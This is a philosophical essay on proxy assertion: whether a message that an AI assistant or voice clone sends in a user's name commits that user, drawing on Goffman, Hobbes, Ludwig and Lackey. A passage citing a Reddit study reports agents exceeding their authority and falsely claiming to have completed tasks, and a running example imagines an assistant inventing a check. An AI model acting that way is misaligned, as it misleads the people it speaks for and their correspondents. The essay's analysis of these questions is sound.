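# Whose assertion is it when an AI speaks in a person's name?

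## What an assertion is, and four ways an AI can speak for someone

People often speak for other people. A press secretary answers questions for a president, a lawyer writes letters for a client, and an office assistant replies to the boss's email. AI systems now do some of this work. An AI assistant acts for a user, for instance by sending messages from the user's accounts. A clone is an AI system built to talk as a particular person, in the first person and often in that person's voice. Either can produce a sentence under the name of someone who has never seen it. If the sentence is false, or makes a promise that nobody keeps, the reader or listener will want to know whose sentence it was.

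Suppose Maya, an analyst, owes a client a report. The client gets a message in her name that an AI system had a part in producing: "I checked the figures on Monday. You will have the corrected report by Friday." Whether Maya told the client anything, or promised anything, depends on what telling and promising are, and on what she and the AI each did.

### Asserting, promising and producing a sentence

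A person can utter a sentence without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, a survey of the field, gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who says this utters the words "it is raining" without saying whether it is. The example rests on the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the force with which a speaker puts it forward. An actor who announces on stage that he works in the biology department utters a whole declarative sentence, but gives the audience no reason to think that he works there.

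J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, separated three things that a speaker does. The speaker utters meaningful words (the locutionary act), does something in uttering them, such as asserting, asking, warning or promising (the illocutionary act), and has an effect on the hearer, who may end up convinced or frightened. Austin thought that an illocutionary act also needs "uptake", meaning that the hearer must notice the words and understand them in the right way, but this is doubtful for assertion. If Bill says that the station is closed just after Lisa has left the room, he has failed to tell Lisa, but he has still asserted that it is closed. A language model's unsent draft in Maya's mail program may be a good English sentence, but it is not yet an illocutionary act, because nobody has asserted it.

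To assert something is to say that it is so, in a way that makes the speaker answerable for its truth. To promise someone that you will do something is to take on an obligation to them to do it. Maya's message contains one of each. "I checked the figures on Monday" is an assertion. A client would hear "You will have the corrected report by Friday" as a promise, although it is worded like a forecast. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) uses a very similar sentence, "The job will be done by three o'clock", as his example of a commissive, Austin's term for an utterance that commits the speaker to a course of action.

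The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished assertions from promises by what the speaker is answerable for. An asserter answers for facts that do not depend on what she does next, while a promiser has to bring the facts about. Both also commit to responding in certain ways if someone queries them or if things go wrong. Hedging shows the difference too, because "Maybe I will do it" is an assertion but "I promise that maybe I will do it" is not a promise. But Neri Marsili, a philosopher of language, has argued that whoever promises to do something also asserts that she will do it, which would explain why we call someone a liar if she promises to phone the repair shop without expecting to. If that is right, and Friday passes without a report, Maya's client can complain of both a broken promise and a false statement.

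### Three accounts of assertion

On an old view, going back at least to Kant, what makes an utterance an assertion is that it expresses a belief. But liars assert things they do not believe, so Kent Bach and Robert Harnish appealed to an intention instead: the speaker intends the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think that the speaker has the belief. Liars intend this as much as honest people do. The account also makes sense of a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed: nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining," though it could well be true. On this view, to find out whose assertion a sentence is, one looks for the person whose belief it expresses and, on Bach and Harnish's version, also for someone who meant to express it. Maya could have the belief without the intention. If she did check the figures, and her assistant told the client so without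 her knowledge, the message would express a belief that she has but did not intend to express.

Another family of accounts defines assertion by a rule. In Timothy Williamson's version, one must assert something only if one knows it. An utterance counts as an assertion if it is subject to the rule, even if the speaker breaks it, so a lie is still an assertion. Much of the evidence comes from how conversations go. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, the speaker cannot avoid answering by saying that she never claimed to know. Others think that truth, belief or good justification is enough. Experiments have not settled the matter. John Turri described a woman whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and most participants denied that she should tell a guest that she owns one, which favours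 a rule requiring truth. Later studies, in which participants were asked whether such statements were permissible, mostly favoured justification. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced the clash to an ambiguity in "should". For Maya's message, it is unclear whom "one" in Williamson's rule refers to. Maya may know that she checked the figures, while the assistant has only a calendar entry to go on. To work out whose assertion it is, we have to ask whose knowledge the rule requires, and who has broken it if nobody knew.

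The remaining account explains assertion by the responsibilities a speaker takes on. Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract, because the speaker accepts penalties if what she said turns out false. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, divides this commitment into two parts. One is accountability, which means that others may criticise the speaker if the statement is false. The other is a duty to defend the statement against fair challenges or take it back. A speaker can have one without the other. A man who maliciously "bets" at a dinner that two absent colleagues are in bed together is open to blame if he had reason to know better, but he can refuse a demand for proof because he only guessed. A competitive debater has to defend a statement but isn't blamed if it is false. Someone who makes an assertion takes on both responsibilities. Peter Pagin showed that commitment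 alone isn't enough, using the sentence "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed". Someone who says this accepts both responsibilities but has not quite claimed that Socrates never existed. Marsili therefore adds that the speaker must present the content as true. To apply the account, one looks for the person whom the client may ask "How do you know?" and who has the standing to withdraw the statement.

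This last account is the easiest to apply to messages that an AI helped produce, because we can often establish who has to answer for a sentence without first deciding what, if anything, a language model believes or knows. But it has a gap. Marsili's definition assumes a speaker who utters an expression, and in the difficult cases the person named at the bottom of the message may have uttered nothing.

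### Goffman's three roles

In "Footing", a chapter of *Forms of Talk*, Goffman argued that the ordinary word "speaker" conflates three roles. The animator, or "the talking machine", produces the sounds. The author selects the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In casual talk one person fills all three roles, so people don't notice the distinction. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, illustrates it with a government: a press secretary does the talking, a speechwriter may have composed the words, and the head of state is responsible for them. In Goffman's own example, a simultaneous interpreter voices a speech that the original speaker is committed to but a third person wrote.

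For Goffman, a principal is a person acting in some capacity, and the same person can change capacities without changing voice, which committee members call changing hats. A message from Maya's work account commits her, if it commits her at all, as an analyst dealing with a client.

Two of Goffman's roles each combine two things that can separate when software is involved. His author picks both the sentiments and the words. If Maya types "tell the client I've checked and they'll get it Friday", she picks the sentiments and the AI picks the words. His principal is both someone whose beliefs the words convey and someone committed to what they mean. These go together for a president reading a speech, but they might not for a person who hasn't seen the message. It is safer to use "principal" for the person in whose name something is said, without assuming that this person is committed to it.

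### Four versions of Maya's message

The message could have reached the client in several ways:

1. An AI drafts it. Maya reads the draft and sends it.
2. Maya's assistant composes it and sends it from her account under her name. She never reads it.
3. The assistant writes to the client as "Maya's assistant". The wording has to change, to something like "Maya checked the figures on Monday. You will have the corrected report by Friday."
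4. A clone says the original words on a call, in Maya's voice.

Goffman had spoken words in mind. For a written message, the closest equivalent to an animator is the person or thing that presents the words to the reader.

| Version | Animator: who utters the words | Author: who composes them | Principal: whose position they state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, Maya reads and sends | Maya | The AI, with Maya for whatever she asked for or changed | Maya |
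| Assistant sends under her name, unread | The assistant | The assistant, following any general instructions from Maya | Maya |
| Assistant writes as "Maya's assistant" | The assistant, openly | The assistant | Maya for the promise; for the report about her, Maya or possibly the assistant |
| Clone speaks on a call | The clone, in Maya's voice | The clone, working from material about Maya | Maya |

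Maya's name fills almost the whole last column because the words are in her name in every version. The versions differ in the other two columns and in how much of them the client can see. When the assistant signs as an assistant, the client knows that someone or something stands between Maya and the words, and can ask Maya directly before relying on them. When it signs as Maya, or when the clone speaks, the client can't see that anything stands between them. The word "I" is much of the reason. Goffman observed that "I" refers both to a figure inside the statement and to the live individual who is producing it. In the message that Maya reads and sends, those are the same person. On the clone's call, "I checked the figures" is a claim about Maya, but it is produced by the clone, which checked nothing, at least not as Maya.

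The entry for the report about Maya in the third version is hedged because "Maya checked the figures on Monday" could be Maya's own statement, passed along by the assistant, or the assistant's statement about Maya. The second reading is possible only if the assistant can assert things, and whether it can is a separate question.

People can now subscribe to software that does most of this. OpenAI launched personal agents named Dots in September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared handing work to one with handing it to an engineer or a chief of staff (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). At the launch, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working while its user is away, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots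 to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide. The agents compete with Meta's personal agent, Muse, and can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites with stored passwords and, for US subscribers, complete purchases once the user approves (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

An agent that sends email through a connected account is the unread message in Maya's name waiting to happen. The openly labelled assistant is on its way as well: Dots will soon have email addresses of their own, so that a user can copy one in on a conversation, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Some uses fall between the versions. One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company's announcement, is a Dot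 that notices a lower price on a television its user recently bought, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user has approved a request. Whether she has read the sentences in which it tells the shop when she bought the set, and for how much, is another matter. (The anthropologist Paul Kockelman has proposed extending Goffman's roles from speech to human action in general, a proposal that Sidnell, in *Reframing footing*, takes up; it would suit agents that buy things as well as write.)

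The ways such delegation goes wrong are fairly well documented, at least among programmers. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in a way its user had not expected. Some agents exceeded their authority. Some claimed to have completed actions they had not, and "I checked the figures on Monday" would be such a claim if the assistant invented the check. In a follow-up, 73 experienced users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. The posts don't show how common these failures are, because people choose what to complain about and many of the communities are devoted to coding. They do show that users who delegate a task also give the agent a good deal of discretion about how to do it, which Mittal and colleagues regard as unavoidable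 when the instructions are a sentence or two of ordinary English.

### Who asserted, who is committed, whom one may blame

When a message like Maya's turns out to be wrong, there are at least three questions to answer: who made the assertion, who is committed to it, and whom the client may blame. People tend to combine these into "Who is responsible?" and expect one answer.

A person can be committed to more than she has asserted. The phrase "the corrected report" presupposes that the earlier report contained mistakes. Nobody in the story asserts that it did, but whoever is responsible for the message can hardly deny it later. Marsili excludes presuppositions like this one, hints, and logical consequences from the definition of assertion because a speaker can be committed to them without having stated them.

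Commitment and blame can also occur separately. Marsili's examples are Galileo, whom the Church forced to declare that the Sun goes round the Earth, and a medieval scholar who says the same on the best evidence of the day. Both are accountable for asserting something false, which is why they need an excuse, and both have one. Maya might be in a similar position if her assistant had been reliable for months and then reported a check that nobody made. If the message does commit her, she owes the client a correction and an honest answer about what happened, but it may still be unfair to blame her. Someone who asserted nothing can also be to blame. If the company that built the assistant sold it knowing that it falsely reported tasks as finished, the client has a grievance against the company, though it would be strange to ask the company how it knows that the figures are right.

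Whether the client can reach anybody also doesn't settle whose assertion it is. A prank caller who lies from a public phone is accountable for the lie even if no one will ever trace the call, because accountability, for Marsili, depends on whether others would be entitled to criticise the caller. The client who receives the unread message can easily find Maya, since her name is on it, but that by itself doesn't make the assertion hers. If it is hers, it must be because of something she did before the assistant wrote the message, such as connecting her account and telling it to deal with her clients.

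## How a spokesperson's words become the principal's assertion

An assistant's message could become Maya's own through authorisation, the act by which she gives another the power to speak for her, within limits. A spokesperson, or proxy, is someone who has that power, and their mandate is the range of things they may say or do with it. Philosophers developed the theory for envoys, lawyers and press officers, so it applies most naturally to the version of the message in which the assistant writes openly as "Maya's assistant": "Maya checked the figures on Monday. You will have the corrected report by Friday." We can assume for now that the assistant can fill a spokesperson's role, though whether it can is a separate question. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), a paper on public statements by machines, allows that a model which cannot assert anything may still produce proxy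 assertions if a human principal authorises or adopts them.

### Hobbes's author and actor

Thomas Hobbes took his vocabulary for representation from the theatre. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), he traces the word "person" to the Latin for an actor's mask or disguise. He calls someone who represents another an "actor", and the one who "owns" the actor's words and deeds the "author". Hobbes's author may have picked none of the words, and so is much closer to Goffman's principal than to Goffman's author, who picks them.

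Hobbes modelled authority on property. An author has a right to do some act, just as an owner has a right to his goods, and an actor who has the author's commission acts by that right. An actor who makes a covenant by authority binds the author as if the author had made it in person, but only within the limits of the commission. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority the actor has does so "at his own peril", because nobody is bound by a covenant he isn't the author of.

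Hobbes then considers the case where the other party has only the actor's word that he is authorized. If the actor fails to show his authority on demand, the other party is released too. If the other party knew from the start that he would get only the actor's word, the covenant stands, but the actor has made himself its author. Hobbes writes that "when the authority is feigned, it obligeth the actor only".

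Under these rules, Maya owes the client a report by Friday if her commission to the assistant covered promising dates. The client sees only the signature and has to take the assistant's word that it did. If Maya never gave the commission, Hobbes's fallback is that the promise binds the assistant, which does the client little good because the assistant has no money or reputation of its own to lose. Hobbes is also mainly interested in covenants. He gives a clear answer about the Friday promise, but "Maya checked the figures on Monday" isn't a covenant. For that sentence, we need to know what a person takes on by asserting something through someone else.

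### What has to be in place

In *Proxy Assertion*, Kirk Ludwig treats the spokesperson as one example of a wider practice in which what one party does counts as another party's act. If I am abroad and someone with my power of attorney signs the closing papers on my house, I have sold my house. If a company's lawyers file the right documents, the company has filed for bankruptcy.

Ludwig explains the "counts as" with chess. The rules specify how a rook moves but not which object is the rook, so two players who are missing a rook can use a bottle top if both treat it as one. A twenty-dollar bill likewise buys things only because people treat it as money, whereas a gun fires whether or not anyone agrees that it is a gun. Following the philosopher John Searle, Ludwig calls a function that depends on people treating something in a certain way a status function. When somebody must exercise their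 own agency to perform the function, as a judge or a goalkeeper does, he calls it a status role. A spokesperson has a status role, and what she says in that role has the status function of committing her principal.

The comparison explains why Ludwig places conditions on the audience as well as on the principal. A bottle top doesn't become a rook just because one player privately decides it is. Similarly, the principal must appoint the spokesperson, and the audience must know of the appointment and must understand and accept the general practice of speaking through spokespersons, including how they are appointed. The spokesperson's words then commit the principal just as his own would have. He stands behind what was said, represents himself as believing it, and entitles the audience to rely on it and on his acting accordingly. If he doesn't believe it, they can call him to account.

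In Maya's case, the first condition requires her to have appointed the assistant to speak to this client, or to her clients generally. The client presumably knows how assistants work, since human assistants existed long before software ones, but has less reason to be sure that Maya appointed this one. "Maya's assistant" at the foot of an email is the assistant's description of itself, and anyone can type it. If Maya wrote last week that her assistant would be in touch about dates, the condition is met. If she didn't, the client has at best some decent evidence, such as the address the message came from, and would be wise to ask her.

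Engineers have begun to work on better evidence. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents should identify themselves to online services, describes a mandate that the human user signs cryptographically. The mandate specifies which services the agent may deal with, which actions it may take, and which of those actions need fresh approval. It also specifies whether the agent may delegate further and when the mandate expires. With each action, the agent supplies one flag to show that it is acting within the mandate and another to show whether a human approved that specific action. The agent can thus show, on demand, something very close to what Hobbes meant by authority. This would help a shop's website more than it would help Maya's client, who is reading an email, and a mandate to "send messages to clients" would not specify what the messages may promise.

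### Three senses of "assert"

In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, replied with a prepared statement that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. The fact-checking site Politifact reported that Obama had asserted this through his spokesman. But Obama himself need not have said anything. He could have been asleep at the time, and a spokesperson can even speak for a principal who is dead. "Assert" must therefore mean something different here than when a person speaks for himself, and Ludwig distinguishes three senses.

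In the ordinary sense, a speaker asserts in her own voice, and she is sincere if she believes what she says. Lewis instead asserted *on behalf of* Obama. His job was to represent Obama as making a claim, and he did not need to believe the claim or have evidence for it. He was sincere if he believed that he was saying what Obama wanted to assert through him. Obama asserted *through* Lewis by appointing him and settling the message, much as a general acts through an army. Obama was sincere if he believed the message.

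Ludwig's other example shows how the distinction affects who is blamed for lying. A spokesman for Richard Nixon denied that anyone had brought the president the decision about Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force analyst who had lost his job. If the denial was false and both Nixon and the spokesman knew it, then according to Ludwig we charge Nixon, not the spokesman, with lying. Nobody expects the spokesman to vouch personally for the president's statements.

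Lewis also had to say "Obama" where Obama would have said "I". If he had announced that "neither I nor any White House official under me" ordered surveillance, people would have thought he was talking about himself, Kevin Lewis. Ludwig thinks this distinguishes a spokesperson from a letter or a tape recording, because the meaning of a spokesperson's words depends on her own situation. For the same reason, the openly labelled assistant has to write "Maya checked the figures" rather than "I checked the figures".

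If the assistant writes on Maya's behalf, Ludwig's account favours reading "Maya checked the figures" as her own statement, not the assistant's statement about her. If the client asks "How do you know?", the question is for Maya, who presumably remembers what she did on Monday. The assistant only has to be right that she wants this said. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) describes a second kind of proxy, which has enough freedom to interpret the principal. This proxy could be seen as asserting things about what the principal believes, and is open to sanction if those claims are unwarranted. In practice the two views are fairly close, since a spokesman who knowingly misreports his principal is also insincere by Ludwig's test.

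Maya and the assistant have separate sincerity conditions, so one can be met when the other is not. If Maya never checked the figures and told the assistant to say that she had, she is insincere and the assistant is not. If the assistant made up the check to reassure the client, it has failed in the one thing a spokesperson has to get right, even if Maya did happen to check the figures on Monday.

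Maya may also be writing for her firm, in which case the principal is a group. Ludwig doesn't think that a group with a spokesperson is an agent with beliefs of its own, so he needs a sincerity condition that doesn't depend on the group's beliefs. He imagines a chess club that will meet in the library if it is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. The members vote on each point separately, and each point wins two thirds of the votes, but a different third votes against it each time. The club officially holds that the library meets all three requirements, although no member believes that it does. Ludwig still considers the club's announcement sincere because the members are jointly committed to acting on it. By the same test, "You will have the corrected report by Friday" is sincere as the firm's statement if the firm is committed to planning on that basis, whatever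 Maya privately expects.

### Gist and detail

Lewis had a text to repeat, but most spokespersons have to answer questions, and principals often choose them because they explain things better than the principal could. Ludwig compares such a spokesperson to a ghostwriter, who knows the principal's views and chooses the words. An AI assistant given a one-line instruction to deal with a client has at least as much freedom.

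On Ludwig's account, a principal who speaks through such a spokesperson asserts what he intended to convey, along with what straightforwardly follows from it. In February 2015 an interviewer asked Marie Harf, a spokeswoman for the US State Department, how better job opportunities could defeat the Islamic State. "Well, I think there's a few stages here," she said, adding that the current one was to take the group's leaders and fighters off the battlefield. The Obama administration is credited with the gist of her answer but not the details of her phrasing, so a journalist could fairly write that the administration asserted that it had a plan in several stages, starting with that one. It would be silly to write that the administration asserted that Marie Harf thinks there are a few stages, although those were her words.

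In *What are Group Speech Acts?*, Ludwig (2020) asks whether a group says its spokesperson's exact words when she chooses them herself. He thinks that if it does, it doesn't say them intentionally, and that "say" may be the wrong verb. Journalists mostly avoid this problem by paraphrasing. When they do quote a principal as saying something through a spokesperson, the quotation marks usually signal that the principal approved the text.

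Spokespersons also speak for themselves while on duty. They call on reporters, make jokes and admit that they don't know the answer, and none of this is the principal's doing. The line between the two roles is easy to abuse. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, speaking for Trump, was asked whether he disbelieved Obama's denial about the phone tapping. She said that she herself wasn't "buying that" and that she couldn't speak for the president on the question. Ludwig thinks this invites viewers to take the remark as Trump's view while leaving his administration free to deny it later. Similarly, if an assistant writes "I think Maya will be done by Friday", Maya can say afterwards that the guess was the assistant's.

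Suppose Maya told the assistant, "tell the client I've checked the figures and the corrected report is coming soon". The assistant added "Monday" from her calendar and "Friday", which it worked out from her other deadlines. Under Ludwig's rule, she has asserted through the assistant that she checked the figures, and has promised the report soon, but both days are more specific than anything she intended. Nobody is likely to care about Monday, but the client may have arranged a board meeting around Friday.

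Here the rule seems to favor the principal too much. What she asserted depends on her intention, which the client has never seen. This does little harm at a press conference, where everyone knows how press officers talk and a reporter can ask again. But a two-sentence email is mostly details. If the client may rely on those details only as far as Maya's instruction covered them, the client can't rely on the words as if Maya had said them herself, which is what proxy assertion was supposed to allow.

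Ludwig gives a partial answer in a footnote. Some proxies, such as the holder of a general power of attorney, have the authority to make decisions as well as report them, so they can commit the principal to something the principal never had in mind. If Maya told the assistant to settle delivery dates with her clients, the promise to deliver on Friday is hers, even though she never thought of Friday. If she told it only to pass on her plans, the promise isn't hers. "Deal with my clients" could mean either, and users give AI assistants many instructions like that.

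### Disavowal, endorsement and silence

Ludwig thinks that a principal may disavow, or publicly deny as his own, any statement that exceeds the spokesperson's mandate. This covers anything off the script if she had one, or anything that clearly contradicts what she was told to convey if she could choose her own words. The principal may also disavow details more specific than he intended. In April 2017 Sean Spicer, then Trump's press secretary, said that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, and nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to that. Mandates are often vague, so some cases have no clear answer. Ludwig observes that this can suit principals, because it lets them edit the record afterward.

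A principal can also adopt words he could have disavowed. He may like the way the spokesperson put it, or decide that she was right to go further than he had asked. From then on he stands behind the words as though he had intended them, even though he didn't when she spoke. Hobbes had a similar idea about people who have lost their reason. Such a person can't count as an author of what a guardian does for him in the meantime, but he can become its author if he recovers and judges it reasonable.

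Silence can have the same effect. Ludwig tentatively suggests that in many contexts a principal who doesn't disavow a statement endorses it by default, even if the spokesperson exceeded her mandate, provided that the principal clearly knows what was said and has had an opportunity to object. If the assistant copies Maya in on Tuesday, and she replies to the client in the same thread about something else without correcting the date, the client can reasonably treat Friday as her date from then on. If she never opened the copy, her silence wouldn't endorse the date, because nobody can infer her approval of something she hasn't seen.

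This rule partly solves the problem about details. Under it, Maya can't wait until Friday to see whether the report is ready and only then explain that the assistant chose the date. But the rule protects the client only when the client can tell that Maya knew about the date.

### Lackey's objections

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who has her own theory of group assertion, thinks Ludwig asks too much of the audience. She imagines a police chief in a sexist town who appoints a woman, Jane, to speak for the department about a murder investigation. Neither the townspeople nor her fellow officers accept her in the role, and the townspeople refuse to listen to her. Lackey thinks Jane is still the department's spokesperson, and that when she makes a statement, the department makes it. Otherwise, prejudice could strip people of the role, and a statement that wasn't the department's when Jane made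 it might become the department's years later, once the town became less sexist.

Ludwig replies that Lackey is looking at too small a community. The chief's power to appoint a spokesperson comes from a legal system that many more people sustain, and laws don't lapse because some people ignore them. The townspeople and the officers know that Jane has the job and are refusing to cooperate with her. Ludwig then considers a harder case, a village where everyone except the spokeswoman, even the police chief, refuses to go along with her appointment and lets a man speak for the police instead. He says that in this case she is the spokesperson only under the rules, while the man is the spokesperson in practice.

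The reply seems right about Jane, but it shifts the requirement of acceptance from the particular people being addressed to a whole community. Maya's client can't undo her assertion by disliking AI and deleting the message, any more than the townspeople can undo the department's. But a client who doesn't know that Maya appointed the assistant differs from Jane's audience, who knew about Jane's appointment and didn't care. The law also settles who appointed Jane and what she was appointed to do. Usually no comparable law covers an assistant, so much more depends on what Maya has told the client.

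Lackey holds that a spokesperson needs authority, whether or not anyone accepts it, and that one of the many ways to get it is for nobody to object. A protester who tells the press on the first day what "we" demand is speaking for herself, but if she keeps doing it and the others let her, she comes to speak for them. In the same way, an assistant that has been answering Maya's clients for months, with her knowledge, could have authority that she never put into words. Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, goes further and argues that only the authority to assert on a group's behalf distinguishes a group's assertions from an individual's.

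Lackey and Ludwig also differ about mistakes, and this matters more for AI. Lackey distinguishes a rogue spokesperson from a bad one. A rogue speaks on matters outside her authority, or isn't exercising it at all, like a whistleblower who uses a press conference to expose her employer. What she says is her own assertion. A bad spokesperson has the authority and uses it, but gets things wrong. Lackey's example is a tobacco company's representative who wasn't paying attention at board meetings and tells the press that the company agrees that smoking causes emphysema. On Lackey's view, the company has asserted this. It can retract the statement, admitting that it said so and taking it back, but it can't disavow it. Ludwig would allow the company to disavow a statement so plainly contrary to its instructions.

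If Maya told her assistant "Wednesday week" and it wrote "Friday", then on Lackey's account Maya told the client Friday and must now take it back. This seems a better answer than Ludwig's for a message like this one, because the assistant was doing the job Maya gave it, on the subject she gave it, and the client couldn't have noticed the slip. Lackey points out that we accept the same result when a mediocre lawyer agrees to a settlement their client didn't want, and concludes that we should choose our representatives carefully. Ludwig's answer is more attractive for remarks like Spicer's, which the audience can see are unlikely to come from the principal.

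### Power, permission and blame

Maya may have only connected her email account and clicked "allow". *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) explains why that could fall short of authorisation. Permission removes a constraint, so the assistant may now read the calendar and send mail. Authorisation transfers a power to do something that will count as the principal's own act. Without that power, the assistant can send the client a message but can't make it Maya's. The transfer needs an agreement between principal and proxy, which can be informal, so an instruction to answer clients might be enough.

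Nobody can transfer a power they don't have. I can't authorise an estate agent to sell a house that I don't own. If Maya's firm requires a manager to approve delivery dates, she can't authorise her assistant to fix them. Garcia-Godinez applies the same rule to wrongdoing, and so holds that someone who orders a killing hasn't authorised it. Maya has no right to lie to her client. If she tells the assistant to say that she checked the figures when she didn't, a strict reading of the rule seems to imply that she never authorised the statement and that the lie isn't hers. Ludwig's verdict on Nixon is much more plausible, and Hobbes too held that the author does the wrong when the actor had bound himself to obey. Garcia-Godinez probably doesn't intend the strict reading, because one of his own examples is an owner who sells a defective house through an agent when both know about the defect. The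 owner had a right to sell the house and authorised the sale, but he made it dishonestly. Maya likewise has a right to tell her client about the state of the figures.

The power to speak for someone can also pass down a chain. Unless the principal has ruled it out, "the proxy of my proxy is my own proxy", so if Maya's assistant brings in a second AI agent to write to the client, that agent could speak for Maya too. Ludwig (2020) adds that how responsible the people at the top of the chain are for what happens at the bottom depends largely on how carefully they made the first appointment, set the policy and kept watch.

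Garcia-Godinez treats blame and compensation separately. The principal and the proxy share the blame, since neither could have produced the act alone, but either may have an excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't their fault. The owner and the agent of the defective house are both to blame for the sale if they knew of the defect or ought to have known. This view is harsher on spokespersons than Ludwig's. Nixon's spokesman would share the blame for the denial if he knew it was false. The two positions are compatible if the spokesman is to blame for helping to deceive the public, while the lie itself is Nixon's.

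Who owes compensation depends on whether the spokesperson stayed within her authority. If a company authorises her to announce that its products meet certain legal standards, and the announcement causes damage, the company must pay. If she ignored relevant information or was careless with her instructions, Garcia-Godinez attributes the specific announcement to her, and she must compensate for the damage. Lackey would call her a bad spokesperson but still attribute the announcement to the company. Garcia-Godinez also thinks that a company that has quietly narrowed its spokesperson's authority may escape liability for what she says before she learns of the change. This is hard on outsiders, who had even less chance of learning of it.

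The same distinction applies to the assistant's "Friday". If Maya gave it the power to set dates, the promise is hers and she is liable if it is broken. If she did not, the promise and the duty to pay fall on the assistant, and that duty is useless if the assistant has no money. Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to be an agent whom the principal has authorised, and he excludes dogs because nobody can authorise a dog, so he may not count the assistant as a proxy at all. He also says that a principal can be liable for failing to supervise a proxy who exceeded the power they were given. On that ground, Maya's client might have a claim against her even if the promise was not hers.

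## Whether the AI can be a speaker or a spokesperson itself

Kevin Lewis, who read out the statement on surveillance for Obama, could also speak for himself, for instance by telling his family what he thought of it. The envoys, lawyers and press officers in the theory of proxy assertion can all speak for themselves too, so philosophers rarely had to ask whether a spokesperson must be a speaker in her own right. The question matters for an AI assistant because, if the role requires a speaker and the assistant isn't one, then nobody fills the role of "Maya's assistant" named at the foot of an email, and something else has to explain how the message could commit Maya.

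### What the role requires

Ludwig describes a spokesperson as someone who means something by her words and has some belief about what her principal wants to say. The bottle top that stands in for a rook means nothing and believes nothing, and an assistant's messages might work in the same way. If Maya and her client both treat the messages as Maya's, the messages have the function of committing her, whether or not the assistant is anything like Kevin Lewis.

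Some philosophers think an AI can't even mean what it writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless, but argues that people can still learn from it through make-believe, by treating the chatbot as a character who is talking to them. In a play, a banana can be a dagger if the audience imagines it as one, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. Make-believe can also carry real information, as when someone explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot.

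This is a fair description of people chatting with something they know to be a program, but it fits Maya's client badly. A client who gets the message sent in Maya's name, which she hasn't read, thinks that Maya wrote it and isn't pretending anything. A client who gets the openly labelled message and arranges a board meeting around it is treating Friday as a real date rather than part of a story.

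Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, lower the requirement instead. On Paul Grice's standard view, a speaker intends to produce a belief in the hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Green and Michel replace intentions with objectives, which don't seem to require consciousness. They would credit a machine with a belief if it represents, say, that the marble is in the bowl, treats this as how the world is, can tell marbles from dice, and can infer that the marble is not in the cup. They would credit it with an objective if it has a similar representation of how to change the world. By that standard, language models are at least candidates. Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots*, describe experiments on two LLaMA models in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers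 shifted that activity, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa.

A spokesperson also needs some understanding of her principal's mind. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models have none, because understanding minds means understanding causes, and models can't learn about causes. This last premise was easier to believe of programs that only continued a text. An assistant that sends a message, reads the reply and changes its plan is acting on the world and observing the result, and people learn much of what they know about causes in this way.

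### What happens to a speaker who is wrong

Improvements in AI do less to answer a different objection, which is about what can happen to the assistant if the client never gets the report. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for being able to assert. The first is that the system's outputs have a descriptive function, which is to state how things are. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't meet this requirement, because it produces "I checked the figures on Monday" only as a likely sentence in a work email. A model that its developers have tuned for correctness may meet it, because being true is then part of what its sentences are for.

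The second requirement is that the people the system deals with can sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. In Williams and Bayne's account of this argument, sanction has three elements: people keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. To show that the first two aren't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People monitor its accuracy and it responds to them, but it still seems wrong to say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

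Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots tuned on human ratings may be in the same position as the thermometer. These chatbots may have the first two elements but not the third, because they have no interests and so nothing can be good or bad for them. A system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

The third element requires the speaker to be the kind of thing that a sanction can hurt. A dying man with no reputation left to protect therefore meets it when he tells his family where the money is, even if no sanction will reach him in time.

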